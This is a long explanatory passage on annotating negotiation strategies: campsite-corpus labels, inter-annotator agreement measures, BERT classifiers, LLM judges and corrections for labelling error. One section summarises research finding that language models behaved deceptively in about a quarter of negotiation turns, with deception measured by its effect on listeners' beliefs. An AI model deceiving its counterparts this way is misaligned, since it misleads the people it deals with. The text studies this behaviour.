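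The second camper then points out that the first had said they didn't care much about large fires, and proposes to take all the firewood, leaving the first camper with the water and one package of food. This message is labelled undervalue-partner and coordination, so it counts as both proself and prosocial. The first camper repeats the terms to check them, the second calls it an alright trade, and the first agrees. These three closing messages are non-strategic.

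Together the campers earned 41 of a possible 42 points. They would have earned all 42 if the first camper had accepted the swap of water for food and the second had also taken the firewood, as the earlier messages suggested. The first camper would then have had 15 points and the second 27. The offer of that swap came closest to the best joint result but has no strategy label, while the refusal has two, both for describing a need.

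### Hard cases

The offer to swap water for food fits the written definition of coordination, which includes offers of a trade, but it did not get the label. The same camper made another conditional offer two messages later, and that one did. The annotators may have seen a concession in the later offer, since it leaves the first camper some food, and only a demand in the earlier one. But the definition accepts either a trade or a mutual concession, and the opening question about preferences got the label without offering either. Chawla and colleagues left coordination and empathy out of their own analysis because annotators agreed on those two labels less often.

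A very one-sided offer can also be labelled coordination, which is a prosocial strategy. *GNOME* (Deshpande, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) prints a campsite message with this label in which a player proposes a deal "that benefits us both" and then asks for one firewood, three food and three water. This would leave the other player with two packages of firewood, worth at most 10 points. The message probably got the label because of its friendly introduction, but a researcher who counts prosocial utterances would not know that the speaker had asked for seven of the nine packages.

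Deshpande and colleagues combined four corpora under a common set of five labels. In the combined data, a buyer's offer of 100 for a board on Craigslist is also labeled as coordination. A model trained on this data therefore learns to treat a simple price offer as coordination, although the campsite annotators left some trade offers without any strategy label.

The example Chan and colleagues use to introduce their benchmark shows the same problem more clearly. The first camper has said that their group is close to a forest and more interested in food than firewood. The second asks for six packages: three of firewood, two of food and one of water. The first refuses and offers two food in exchange for two water and all the firewood, which would give the first camper six packages instead. This counteroffer is labelled "promote coordination". The second camper then asks for only five packages,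 giving up one of food, and adds that someone so close to the forest "won't need firewood". This reply is labelled "no intention".

That last message looks like a clear case of undervalue-partner. Telling the other side that they wouldn't need more firewood is almost the example that Chawla and colleagues give in their definition. The label seems to apply even if the camper was only repeating what the other had said about the forest, since the annotators used it for the same kind of reminder, about large fires, in the labelled negotiation above. As labelled, a demand for six packages counts as prosocial, while a smaller demand that also tries to talk down the other side's needs isn't counted as a strategy.

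Earlier in the same conversation, the first camper says that their group needs all three items, adds that they want a deal "that's fair for you", and asks what the other family needs. The message has three labels: "describe need", "discover preference" and "call out fairness". Because "call out fairness" comes from vouch-fairness, the promise of a fair deal counts as a proself appeal, although taken literally it is an offer to look after the other side. A speaker could make such a promise insincerely, to make a later demand easier to accept, but the message probably got the label just for the word "fair". In the other conversation, the second camper approves the final terms as "an alright trade". That message has no strategy label, even though the definition of vouch-fairness includes acknowledging a fair deal.

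The nine labels also include one for asking about preferences but none for stating them. Campers can reveal a preference by arguing that they need an item or saying they can do without one, and both kinds of statement have labels. A plain statement of what a camper would like is harder to label. In the labelled negotiation, the first camper's wish for extra water gets no need label, but in Chan and colleagues' example, a camper who would be "more interested in" having enough food does get one. This gap is awkward because good trades in this task depend on knowing the other side's ranking.

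Sometimes the annotators and the counterpart seem to understand a message differently. In one worked example that Chan and colleagues give to models, a camper who has been asked about running short of supplies thinks they're fine but isn't sure. Their husband has bought filter straws for drinking from the lake, but they don't really trust the straws. The example's correct answer is "build rapport" and "no need". The other camper replies, "Sounds like you need water too", and offers two packages. Whatever the first camper meant, the negotiation continued on the basis that they needed water. Predicting this reaction would show a useful understanding of the conversation, but it would earn a model no credit on the intention question.

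### Missing labels for offers, concessions, threats and lies

Some messages are difficult to label because the scheme has no category for what they mainly do. The labels can't show, for instance, whether anyone followed the tutorial's first piece of advice, which was to start with a high offer. In *Are LLMs Effective Negotiators?*, Kwon, Weiss and colleagues (2024) ran into this limit when they built 35 tests from four negotiation corpora. They used the campsite corpus to test whether models could identify strategies, but used other corpora to test whether models could recognise a proposal or extract the number of items in an offer.

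Kwon and colleagues print a campsite conversation that shows what a record of offers would add. One player values water at 5 points, firewood at 4 and food at 3. The counterpart offers this player two water and three firewood, worth 22 points. The player mentions an unexpected guest and asks for a package of food, and the counterpart agrees, which raises the total to 25. The counterpart then says they could probably use one firewood, though it isn't very important to them. The player gives it up and is left with 21 points, one fewer than in the counterpart's original offer.

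Strategy labels could show that both players described their needs in a friendly way, but not that one player won three points and then gave away four for nothing in return. According to its Hugging Face page, the corpus stores each player's ranking and submitted deals separately from the strategy labels. A researcher can therefore calculate a negotiation's outcome without further annotation, but has to read the messages to find out how the players reached it.

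Concessions matter particularly when comparing negotiators who use similar language. Two AI agents that both explain their needs and ask about preferences could have almost identical label counts, even if one gives way whenever the counterpart objects. The house-price scheme of Heddaya and colleagues has a label for moving towards the other side's offer, and a researcher could add a similar one to the campsite scheme. Some researchers have kept the campsite data but replaced the labels. *PRISMA* (2026) takes scenarios from the corpus for new conversations and uses its own 12 strategies for managing emotions.

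Threats have no label either, although the arms-control researchers of the 1970s had one for them. An annotator would have to label "Give me the water or I'm walking away" as self-need, some form of vouch-fairness or non-strategic. Few campers had much reason to make this threat, because walking away would usually hurt both sides. AI agents may face more determined counterparts, like the scripted teammate in the tests by Wu and colleagues, who threatens to leave. A study of how agents respond to such pressure needs to record when it occurs.

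Deception is harder to label because the wording may be ordinary. A camper's claim to need water gets the same label whether water is their highest or lowest priority. In *Bridging Semantics and Strategy*, Singh (2026) similarly criticizes text-only models for treating offers, threats and bluffs as differences in meaning without accounting for the hidden limits and alternatives behind them.

The second camper in the labelled negotiation may have been bluffing a little. They asked for firewood first, although food was their highest priority. Later they said water was a little important to them, although it was their lowest priority and they had written beforehand that their group didn't drink it often. Neither statement is strictly false, since every package was worth at least three points, but the first camper could easily have concluded that firewood mattered most to the second. The message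 containing the remark about water is labelled coordination, which is a prosocial strategy, even though the remark may have been a bluff.

Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL*, measure deception by its effect on the listener. An LLM estimates what the listener believes after each message, and the researchers calculate how far those beliefs are from the truth. This method can detect a misleading impression created by vague statements and omissions, even if no single sentence is false. The measure matched human judgements of deception better than the others they tested, including a count of false statements. Eight models, including GPT-3.5 and versions of Llama 3.1, behaved deceptively in about 26% of turns even when their instructions seemed harmless.

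The campsite corpus would suit this method because it records the true rankings that the listener is trying to guess. A researcher could compare these rankings with the listener's likely beliefs after each message. The comparison would probably flag the second camper's opening request for firewood. It might also flag the story about the filter straws if the speaker really had enough water and the listener misunderstood. A measure based only on the listener's beliefs can't tell a successful bluff from an honest misunderstanding. Abdulhai and colleagues note that philosophers disagree about whether deception has to be intentional, and anyone adding a deception label to the campsite scheme would have to decide that before annotating.

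## How far human annotators agree

Strategy labels are useful for research only if different people would mostly assign the same ones to the same message. To test this, annotators usually apply draft guidelines to a few trial dialogues, compare their labels, and revise the guidelines where they disagree. They then label new dialogues independently and calculate how well their labels match. The dialogues must be new because annotators who have already argued about a message will probably agree on it next time, even if the guidelines are vague.

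Chawla and colleagues followed this procedure for the campsite corpus. After using five dialogues to settle the guidelines, the three annotators measured agreement on ten others, containing about 120 utterances, which is a small sample of the 396 dialogues in the set. They presumably divided most of the rest among themselves. If so, each person's mistakes and habits would have entered the data unchecked. New annotators working only from the written definitions might also agree less than these three did.

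### Correcting for chance

The simplest measure is the percentage of utterances on which annotators agree, but it is misleading when a label is rare. Suppose two annotators read 120 utterances, looking for one strategy. Both mark it on the same 3 utterances, and each marks it alone on 3 others:

| | Second annotator marks it | Second annotator doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| First annotator marks it | 3 | 3 |
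| First annotator doesn't | 3 | 111 |

The two annotators agree on 114 of the 120 utterances (95%), but in 111 of those neither marked the strategy. Each annotator marked it in six utterances, only three of which the other also marked.

Chawla and colleagues used Krippendorff's alpha, which compares the annotators' disagreement with the amount that chance would produce:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ expected disagreement)

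Alpha is 1 when annotators always agree and about 0 when their labels match no better than chance. In the example, the observed disagreement is 6/120, or 0.05. The expected disagreement is the probability that two of the 240 judgements (12 yes and 228 no), picked at random, differ. This is 2 × 12 × 228 ÷ (240 × 239), or 0.0954. Alpha is therefore 1 − 0.05/0.0954, or about 0.48. When a label is rare, alpha is usually a little lower than the probability that a second annotator will confirm a label the first has assigned, which is one half here.

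Gwet's AC1, a more recent coefficient, gives a very different result. If a is the raw agreement and p is the average share of utterances that the annotators mark, then

AC1 = (a − g) ÷ (1 − g), where g = 2p(1 − p)

Here p is 0.05, so g is 0.095 and AC1 is about 0.94. The statistician Kilem Gwet assumed that annotators guess on only some items, and that a lopsided split between yes and no means they rarely guess. AC1 therefore makes only a small correction for chance when a label is rare.

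People who prefer AC1 argue that alpha and the various forms of kappa, which correct for chance in a similar way, are too harsh on rare labels. It can seem absurd to call agreement poor when two people gave the same answer 95% of the time. *A comparison of Cohen's Kappa and Gwet's AC1 when calculating inter-rater reliability* reports that one pair of raters diagnosing a personality disorder had a kappa of 0.565 and an AC1 of 0.757 on the same data.

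The strongest criticism of AC1 is that its g, 2p(1 − p), is the probability that two independent annotators will disagree, so AC1 compares observed agreement with expected disagreement. Vach and Gerke (2023) make this point in *Gwet's AC1 is not a substitute for Cohen's kappa*. If raw agreement stays the same while a label becomes rarer, kappa falls and AC1 rises. If the two annotators in the example had ignored the text and each marked 5% of the utterances at random, their expected agreement would be 90.5% across all utterances. Alpha would be about 0, but AC1 would be about 0.90.

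Alpha is the better guide for counting strategies. A researcher who wants to know how often negotiators appeal to fairness needs to trust the appeals that annotators found, and agreement about the many messages without one doesn't help much. Studies could avoid most of the problem by publishing the four counts in a table like the one above, so that readers can calculate either coefficient.

### Agreement on the campsite labels

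The right-hand column below gives the expected count of each label in 120 utterances if the ten test dialogues resembled the rest of the annotated corpus.

| Label | Alpha | Expected uses in 120 utterances |
|---|---|---|
| Other-need | 0.89 | 11 |
| Small talk | 0.81 | 27 |
| No-need | 0.77 | 5 |
| Elicit-preference | 0.77 | 10 |
| Self-need | 0.75 | 25 |
| Undervalue-partner | 0.72 | 3 |
| Vouch-fairness | 0.62 | 11 |
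| Empathy | 0.42 | 7 |
| Coordination | 0.42 | 15 |

If one annotator marked an utterance as other-need, another would have done the same about nine times in ten, compared with only about half the time for coordination. Coordination is the third most common strategy, and no-need, the second rarest, has a much higher alpha than coordination, so rarity doesn't explain the difference.

Rarity makes some of the figures less certain. The alpha for undervalue-partner probably depends on three or four utterances. In the worked example, changing a single answer could lower alpha from 0.48 to 0.34 or raise it to 0.60, so small differences between the labels in the table mean little. The gap between other-need and coordination is much harder to attribute to chance.

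Chawla and colleagues left empathy and coordination out of their own analysis but released the annotations, which Chan and colleagues then used as correct answers in NegotiationToM. The two labels make up 833 of the 4,403 strategy labels in the corpus, or 19%. When a model's answer differs from one of these labels, it may still match what another expert would have chosen.

The choice of coefficient also affects comparisons with other corpora. Li and colleagues had three experts label 128 Diplomacy messages and reported an average AC1 of 0.678 across their eight tactics. They chose AC1 because several of the tactics were rare. The 0.42 for coordination in the campsite corpus is lower, but it is not an AC1 value. With AC1, again assuming typical test dialogues, coordination would score about 0.84 and empathy about 0.93, so the two least reliable campsite labels would both score above the Diplomacy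 average.

This doesn't prove that the Diplomacy labels are worse, because the average depends on how common each tactic was. When annotators mark half of all messages, AC1 and kappa are nearly equal. Li and colleagues call their agreement "substantial", a term from a scale other researchers devised for kappa. Vach and Gerke advise against using that scale for AC1, which tends to give higher values.

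### Agreement on what campers want

Five students annotated the campers' desires and beliefs. During the first 100 rounds of conversation, Chan and colleagues checked the students' work and explained their typical mistakes to them. Agreement was 0.79 on Fleiss's kappa, a version of kappa for more than two annotators. Chan and colleagues report this as 79%, which does not mean that the students agreed on 79% of their answers.

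The students agreed most about a camper's highest priority, with kappas of 0.83 for the camper's own preferences and 0.85 for the other camper's beliefs about them. The kappas were 0.72 and 0.74 for the middle priority, and about 0.79 in both cases for the lowest. People tend to say what they want most and what they can do without, so annotators often have to work out the middle item by elimination.

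The conversation with the camper near the forest shows how much inference this can take. The annotation ranks the camper's priorities as food, water, then firewood. But the camper said only that they needed all three items and cared more about food than firewood, so water could just as well have been their highest priority.

Good agreement also doesn't mean that the annotators found the true preferences. For the other camper in the same conversation, the annotation first has food at the top, then firewood once the camper asks for one food instead of two. Since the real ranking never changes, at least one of these annotations must differ from it. The students had to record what the conversation suggested at each point, so if a camper bluffs convincingly, all five may agree on the wrong ranking.

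### An older scheme for online negotiations

Negotiation researchers had similar difficulties long before language models. In *From Words to Numbers*, Srnka and Koeszegi (2007) studied 40 online negotiations in which students in Austria bargained with students in Taiwan over price, quality, delivery and payment. They adapted a later version of Bargaining Process Analysis, the scheme from research on diplomacy, and had two coders give each unit a single label. With 56 detailed categories, the coders reached a kappa of only 0.65.

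To find out why, Srnka and Koeszegi tabulated the categories the two coders had chosen for each unit. The coders almost always agreed on greetings, signatures and other formalities. But of the 222 units that one coder classed as persuasive, the other classed only 85 as persuasive and 114 as "task-oriented", a category that includes giving and requesting information. Random slips would be unlikely to produce this pattern, so the coders seem to have drawn the boundary between informing and persuading in different places.

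Srnka and Koeszegi rewrote the definitions, cut the scheme to 40 categories and had the coders label the material again. Kappa rose to 0.84. Some of that improvement may have come from the coders' discussions of the same messages, so a test on new negotiations would be more informative. Agreement still ranged from 0.935 for formalities to 0.55 for tactical behaviour, such as threats, promises and mentions of other suppliers. As in the campsite corpus, some of the categories that matter most for bargaining were among the hardest to apply.

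A scheme with many categories can still be reliable. In *NegotiAct*, Jäckel, Zerres and colleagues (2024) combined ideas from 89 earlier schemes into 47 codes with a detailed manual, and reported a kappa of 0.80 for 18 videotaped negotiations. The video may have helped by preserving nonverbal cues. Srnka and Koeszegi thought that tactics were hard to code partly because written messages lack these cues.

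### Why some labels are harder

Annotators find a label easier to apply when the wording makes it obvious. A camper who mentions children or elderly relatives is probably describing somebody else's need, which may be why other-need has the highest alpha. To recognise coordination, annotators have to decide whether an offer promotes a joint solution or just states a demand. They can't observe the speaker's intention, and the same words could serve either purpose.

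A sentence can also fit more than one label. Chawla and colleagues give "That would leave me with no water" as an example of vouch-fairness, but it also expresses the speaker's need for water. Their annotators could assign more than one label to a message, so they could disagree about how many strategies it contained as well as which ones. Srnka and Koeszegi's coders had to choose one label per unit, which probably contributed to the confusion between informing and persuading, because negotiators often give information to persuade.

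Context can change the interpretation too. In the labelled campsite negotiation, the first camper's friendly reply about bigger fires got the empathy label, and on its own the remark sounds kind. But the camper's group didn't care much for fires, so the camper may just have been pleased that the other side wanted something easy to give up. An annotator who gives more weight to the bargaining situation could reasonably omit the label.

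Researchers can raise agreement by merging categories, but they lose detail. For example, Chan and colleagues combined self-need and other-need, which removed any disagreement about whose need a camper was describing. Srnka and Koeszegi recommend starting with precise categories and improving the rules for applying them, because researchers can merge detailed labels later but would have to recode the transcripts to split broad ones.

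### Disagreement as error and as information

Many researchers expect a coding scheme to produce the same labels whoever applies it. They treat disagreement as measurement error, which annotators should remove by improving the rules and correcting mistakes. Srnka and Koeszegi's coders discussed their remaining differences with the aim of reaching complete agreement. This has good practical reasons behind it, since random mistakes in labels usually make the relationship between a strategy and the deals reached look weaker than it is. Consistent differences between annotators can do more damage. If one annotator labels the human negotiations and another labels those of AI agents, a difference between the annotators could look like a difference between people and machines.

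Others, especially in qualitative research, put more trust in a reader who knows the material well, and don't expect every reader to interpret it the same way. Disagreement may then be a sign that a message is ambiguous, like the one about the filter straws. Negotiators may be vague on purpose, to hint at a preference without committing themselves. If annotators settle on a single label, later users of the data won't see this ambiguity. Keeping each annotator's answer preserves it and lets researchers train models on the spread of answers.

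Within the same corpus, annotators may disagree about some messages because of error and about others because the messages are ambiguous. If an annotator withdraws a label after rereading the message, the label was probably a slip. If two annotators consistently draw the boundary between two strategies in different places, the definitions probably need work. Disagreement that continues after they clarify the rules is better evidence of ambiguity.

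The low alpha for coordination seems to be due at least partly to its definition, which covers both specific trade offers and general remarks about working together. Splitting the label in two and testing both new labels on new dialogues would show whether agreement improves. Agreement on empathy may be harder to improve, because annotators have to judge whether a kind remark responds to the other person's situation or is just good manners.

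## Labelling by machine

Chawla and colleagues labelled fewer than half of their campsite conversations by hand. The Diplomacy collection that Li and colleagues wanted to study has 4,000 games, far more than three experts could read. To label dialogue on this scale, researchers either train a classifier on messages that people have labelled or give an LLM the definitions and ask it to apply them. Some also have an LLM propose the categories.

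### Classifiers trained on labelled messages

Chawla and colleagues built their 2021 classifier on BERT, an early Google language model that is small by today's standards. BERT converts each word of a text into a list of numbers that depends on the surrounding words. A small extra layer learns from labelled examples to turn those numbers into a yes or no for a given strategy.

They first trained a separate copy of BERT for each label and measured it with the F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of assigned labels that are right) and recall (the share of true labels the model finds). Out of 100, small talk scored 81.6, but undervalue-partner scored 20.4 and no-need only 16.4. The right answer for a rare strategy is nearly always no, so a model trained on few positive examples tends to learn to answer no nearly every time.

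Their remedy was to train one model on seven labels together, leaving out empathy and coordination. It works as follows:

1. The program joins the message to the three before it, and a single copy of BERT, shared by all the labels, encodes the text.
2. For each label, a separate attention layer learns which words to weight most. In one message about hungry children, the layer for other-need puts most weight on "we".
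3. The program adds a signal for how far into the conversation the message comes.
4. A final layer for each label gives a yes or no.

The labels share an encoder, so what the model learns from 964 examples of self-need can help it recognise no-need, which has only 196. The score for no-need rose to 36.4, then to 46.2 when Chawla and colleagues duplicated every training message that contained a strategy and trained BERT to predict hidden words in the unannotated campsite conversations. The final model averaged 68.3 across the seven labels. It got all seven right for 70.2% of utterances, compared with 39.6% for a program that always predicts "no strategy".

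One way to judge a machine's F1 score is to compare it with a person's, calculated by treating another person's labels as correct. If both people use a label in a share p of messages, their alpha converts to an F1 score of roughly 1 − (1 − alpha)(1 − p). The third column below converts the agreement figures for the campsite labels in this way.

| Label | Uses in the corpus | One annotator against another (approximate F1) | Classifier (F1) |
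|---|---|---|---|
| Other-need | 409 | 90 | 79 |
| Small talk | 1,054 | 85 | 83 |
| Self-need | 964 | 80 | 75 |
| Elicit-preference | 377 | 79 | 82 |
| No-need | 196 | 78 | 46 |
| Undervalue-partner | 131 | 73 | 47 |
| Vouch-fairness | 439 | 66 | 66 |

The human figures come from only ten conversations, so small differences between them and the classifier's scores mean little. The classifier seems to have been about as good as a second annotator at identifying small talk, questions about preferences and appeals to fairness. Its score for appeals to fairness (vouch-fairness) is mediocre because people disagree about that label too. It did much worse than a second annotator on the two rarest labels, because it had few examples to learn from, while people can apply a rare label from its definition.

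### Language models as judges

An LLM can also label a message when given a prompt containing the message and the scheme's definitions. Researchers call a model used this way an LLM judge. It needs no training set, but someone still has to label a sample by hand to check whether it works.

Skipping that check can hide large errors, as Friedman, Cho and colleagues (2024) found in *An Application of Large Language Models to Coding Negotiation Transcripts*. They cut NegotiAct's 47 codes to 19. The codes they dropped included lying, omission and extreme opening offers, which a coder can't recognise without seeing the negotiators' private instructions. Their prompt defined each remaining code and gave sentences written to be clear examples of it. Claude 2, a 2023 Anthropic model, classified 96% of similar sentences correctly, but it matched the human coders only 30% of the time on four real transcripts.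 People in real negotiations speak in fragments, and the human coders had used the rest of the conversation to interpret them.

Friedman and colleagues switched to a 13-code scheme and put five complete coded transcripts in the prompt. The match rose to 70%, and to 73% with the newer Claude 3 Opus. On transcripts from other negotiation exercises it was 65%. The model often confused giving information with giving reasons, a distinction on which Srnka and Koeszegi's human coders also disagreed. More detailed instructions for those codes helped. The researchers also ran every transcript five times and kept a code only if at least three runs agreed. Repetition removes some random variation, but it may not correct consistent errors, such as misapplying a code's definition in every run.

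Friedman and colleagues then showed 100 of the mismatches to new coders, without revealing which label came from the model. The new coders preferred the model's label 68% of the time, so the researchers estimated that the model was right in 91% of cases (the 73% that matched plus 68% of the rest). That is probably too high, because it assumes that the model and the original coders were never wrong together, and because the new coders had to pick one of the two labels even if neither fitted. Still, the test shows that many of the human labels were wrong.

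### The Diplomacy judge

Li and colleagues tested three small open models, each with about 8 billion parameters, on the 128 Diplomacy messages that their three experts had labelled. They tried four prompts:

- the eight yes-or-no questions alone
- the questions with examples of messages that contain each tactic
- the longer instructions that crowd workers had received in the earlier study by Jaidka and colleagues
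- those instructions with examples

Given only the questions, all three models agreed poorly with the experts. The instructions consistently improved agreement, and the examples improved it most. Alibaba's Qwen3-8B did best when it had both, and Li and colleagues used it to label the 4,000 games. The crowd workers had the same instructions but agreed with the experts less than the models did, with an average AC1 below 0.61, so a small model with a good prompt was the better choice here.

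Agreement was highest for apologies and compliments, near the top for reassurance, and lowest for personal thoughts. The high score for apologies may not mean that the judge detects them reliably, because AC1 tends to be high for rare labels. A judge that never marked a tactic occurring in 5% of messages would have an AC1 of about 0.95. A sample of 128 messages would contain only about six examples of such a tactic, too few to measure what share of them the judge finds.

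### Judges built on current models

More capable models do not remove the problem. In *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard*, Yao, Zou and Hawkins (2026) had pairs of LLM agents divide a pool of resources over four rounds, talking before each decision. Each agent needed particular combinations of resources for private projects. To find out what went wrong in the conversations, the researchers had Gemini 3.1 Pro label all 2,880 rounds using a detailed rubric. They compared its labels with human ones on 40 rounds, and tried Claude Opus 4.6 with a more specialised rubric on the three labels where Gemini had done worst.

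| Label | People | Gemini 3.1 Pro (kappa) | Claude Opus 4.6 (kappa) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threatening language | 5% | 7.5% (0.79) | – |
| Fairness appeal | 20% | 27.5% (0.66) | – |
| Abandoning an agreement | 20% | 22.5% (0.63) | – |
| Withdrawing from coordination | 42.5% | 20% (0.40) | 47.5% (0.70) |
| Volunteering project details | 50% | 67.5% (0.25) | 72.5% (0.45) |
| Recovering from a misunderstanding | 15% | 47.5% (0.12) | 40% (0.30) |

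The judges did fairly well when the wording made the label obvious, as with threats and appeals to fairness. To mark a recovery, a judge has to notice that the agents misunderstood each other, that one of them tried to fix it and that the attempt improved their shared understanding. Gemini marked recoveries in more than three times as many rounds as people did, and Claude in nearly three times as many. The rubric for volunteering details, a seemingly simple label, has a long list of exclusions, such as details that the agent gave only because its partner asked. Yao and colleagues treat the labels as exploratory and base their main results on the resources the agents took.

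A low kappa between a judge and people can be due to the judge or the label, and researchers can only tell which if they also measure agreement between people. In *Lies We Can See* (2026), Qwen3.6-27B labelled 23 kinds of deceptive act in the logs of agents playing a game with an impostor. It agreed with people almost as closely as they agreed with each other (a kappa of 0.71, compared with 0.79).

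Similar kappas can result from different mistakes, however. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026) classifies how chatbots respond when a user disagrees with them. For its four-way label on what happens to the disputed claim, the judge's kappa with a person was 0.52, and two people had a kappa of 0.54 with each other. The study attributes much of the difficulty to fine distinctions between categories. But when the two people agreed with each other, the judge matched them only 45% of the time, which suggests that ambiguous messages were not the main problem. The match rate rose to 85% when the researchers merged the four categories into two.

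### Categories proposed by a model

A judge with a fixed scheme can only find the strategies that its designers thought of. Shah, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Rationalis?*, let a model name the strategies instead. They used the house-price task of Heddaya and colleagues, with the original human negotiations and new ones between copies of four small OpenAI models. Their procedure had four stages:

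1. GPT-4.1, also from OpenAI, described the strategy in each turn. The prompt told it to play an economist, a statistician, a linguist and a cognitive scientist who refine the answer together. Human raters found the results more accurate and more varied than those of simpler prompts.
2. This produced 72 different labels. A second model turned each label into a list of numbers representing its meaning, and a clustering program sorted similar labels into 22 groups.
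3. People merged overlapping groups, corrected misplaced labels and removed noise, which left 12 categories.
4. Three annotators checked a sample. Their agreement with each other was 0.67 on Fleiss's kappa, and the average agreement between the model and people was 0.62.

The model therefore agreed with people nearly as well as they agreed with each other, but this doesn't show that the 12 categories are the right ones. One of them, "Anchoring & Gradual Concession", combines opening with an ambitious price and later giving ground. Heddaya and colleagues label those moves separately, and a researcher studying who concedes would want them separate. Clustering by meaning groups labels that sound alike, even if the moves they describe work differently in a negotiation.

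The method is most useful for exploring a new kind of conversation. Yao and colleagues used it that way, having a model suggest patterns before people wrote the final rubric. The method's categories are harder to use for comparing studies, because a different set of transcripts or a different model would probably produce a different list.

### Soft labels

All these methods give a yes-or-no answer, even for messages that two experts would read differently. A soft label instead scores each strategy, so a message can be mostly an offer and partly an appeal to fairness. In *LLM-Based Zero-Shot Soft Labeling for Anticipating Disagreement in Negotiation Dialogues*, Watanabe and Fujita (2026) produced such scores with an embedding model, which places texts with similar meanings close together. Their method is zero-shot, meaning it needs no labelled examples.

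They compared the scores with labels assigned by a set of rules. At best, the rule-based label was among the three highest-scoring labels 87% of the time. This is a lenient test, since with ten labels a random guess would pass it 30% of the time. Some of the failures were due to errors in the rules, so a better method might not have scored much higher.

Watanabe and Fujita then used the labels to predict whether a negotiation would end in agreement. Soft labels were especially helpful when the predictor had seen only the first part of the conversation, and they worked better on kinds of negotiation absent from the training data. An early message can often be interpreted in several ways, and a hard label keeps only one. But the scores do not measure human disagreement. A score of 0.4 for empathy can't be taken to mean that four annotators in ten would choose it unless someone has checked the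 scores against several people's answers.

### What labelling errors do to a count

Most studies use machine labels to count strategies, and the errors do not simply average out. A judge can miss a strategy or mark one that isn't there. Its sensitivity is the share of true cases that it marks, and its specificity is the share of other messages that it correctly leaves unmarked. Together they determine the rate that a study will report:

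reported rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Labelling errors distort the counts of rare labels most. In the campsite corpus, 131 of the 4,615 utterances have the label undervalue-partner. Even a judge with 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity would mark 118 of these, along with 5% of the other 4,484, or 224 utterances. The total of 342 is 2.6 times the true count, and about two-thirds of the marks would be wrong.

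If a researcher knows both error rates, the equation can be solved for the true rate:

true rate = (reported rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

This is the Rogan–Gladen estimator of 1978. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends using it for LLM judges and reporting a confidence interval with the corrected figure.

The correction cuts the rate of fairness appeals in the resource game by more than half. People marked 8 of the 40 test rounds as containing such appeals, and Gemini marked 11. Given the kappa of 0.66, both must have marked the same 7 rounds. Gemini therefore found 7 of the 8 true cases and wrongly marked 4 of the other 32 rounds, so its sensitivity and specificity were both 87.5%. In the full set, it marked 502 of 2,880 rounds, a reported rate of 17.4%. The corrected rate is (0.174 − 0.125) ÷ 0.75, or about 6.6%.

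That figure depends heavily on the four false alarms. With two, the corrected rate would be about 14%, and with six it would be below zero. Forty rounds are too few to estimate how often the agents appealed to fairness, but they are enough to show that the reported 17.4% could be far too high.

A judge that misses many cases makes the reported rate too low. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a judge that checked conversations between customers and a commercial agent and caught only about a fifth of the known types of defect. If a judge finds 20% of the true cases and raises no false alarms, a reported rate of 10% means a true rate of 50%, and a reported rate of zero is very little evidence that there are no true cases.

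Errors also shrink the measured differences between negotiators. Suppose one agent appeals to fairness in 10% of rounds and another in 30%, and the judge is as accurate as Gemini was in the test. The reported rates would be 20% and 35%, so a threefold difference would look less than twofold. The agents would still be ranked correctly, as long as the judge made errors at the same rate for both.

### One judge for several kinds of text

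That condition may fail when a study compares people with AI agents. Li and colleagues checked their judge on messages written by people, then used the same method on messages written by models. The models wrote more formulaic assurances, such as promises to continue working together, and a judge might mark these as rapport more readily than a person would. Suppose people and agents both use a tactic in 10% of messages, and the judge finds 87.5% of the true cases in each group. If it also wrongly marks 5% of the other human messages and 12.5% of the other agent messages, the study will report rates of 13% for people and 20% for agents, even though the true rates are the same.

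Six labelled messages from models in the same study suggest another risk. Three are marked as containing an apology, although none does. One of these thanks an ally for their confidence and promises continued commitment. This is probably a clerical error, because the prompt asks about compliments (including greetings) fourth and apologies sixth, but the printed table lists apologies fourth. The marks fit the messages well when they are read in the prompt's order. If the same error affected the study's totals, some of the results reported for apologies would be results for compliments. A person reading a few dozen labelled messages would notice an error like this, but it would not affect an agreement score calculated at an earlier stage.

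Researchers also worry about judges that resemble the agents they label. GPT-4.1 came from the same developer as all four agents in the house-price study. It might detect a strategy more easily in phrasing like its own, or miss the strategy because that phrasing is its norm. Yao and colleagues mostly avoided this problem by using a Google model to judge three agents from other developers. For three labels, however, they used one Claude model to judge conversations that included another.

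Choosing a judge from another developer may not be enough. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) had two judges mark exam answers as right or wrong and measured each judge by sensitivity plus specificity minus one, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a useless one. On biology questions, a Gemma judge from Google scored 0.18 on answers from a smaller Gemma model and 0.53 on answers from a Qwen model. A judge from another developer, Mistral, had nearly the same gap, scoring 0.09 and 0.38, so something about the Gemma answers evidently made them hard for both judges. The gaps were much smaller on mathematics questions.

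Correcting two models' results with a single pair of error rates can make the comparison between them worse. In one of Fiedler's comparisons, the less accurate model came out ahead with high confidence after correction. Fiedler recommends measuring the judge's errors separately for each model before using one correction for both. A study of four agents and a group of people would therefore need five hand-labelled samples. Undervalue-partner is so rare that a sample of 100 messages would contain only about three examples of it.

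## Which strategies go with better deals

An accurate count of strategies helps little in judging a negotiator's skill unless the strategies affect the result. Most researchers who study this correlate how often negotiators use a strategy with how well they do. A correlation, written r, ranges from −1 to 1. Its square is the share of the variation in one measure that a straight-line relationship with the other accounts for, so an r of 0.2 accounts for 4%. Nearly all the correlations between strategies and results in this section are that small or smaller, so they leave most of the difference between negotiators' results unexplained.

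### Points and ratings at the campsite

Chawla and colleagues counted how often each of the seven more reliable labels appeared for each player in the 396 annotated conversations, then correlated the counts with the players' points and ratings. An asterisk marks a correlation that is significant at the 5% level.

| Strategy | Own points | Counterpart's points | Joint points | Own liking for counterpart | Counterpart's liking for speaker |
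|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small talk | −0.002 | −0.025 | −0.022 | 0.115* | 0.127* |
| No-need | −0.066 | 0.063 | −0.003 | 0.023 | 0.089* |
| Elicit-preference | 0.055 | 0.010 | 0.053 | 0.015 | 0.055 |
| Undervalue-partner | 0.008 | −0.054 | −0.037 | −0.112* | −0.151* |
| Vouch-fairness | −0.084* | −0.090* | −0.140* | −0.196* | −0.180* |
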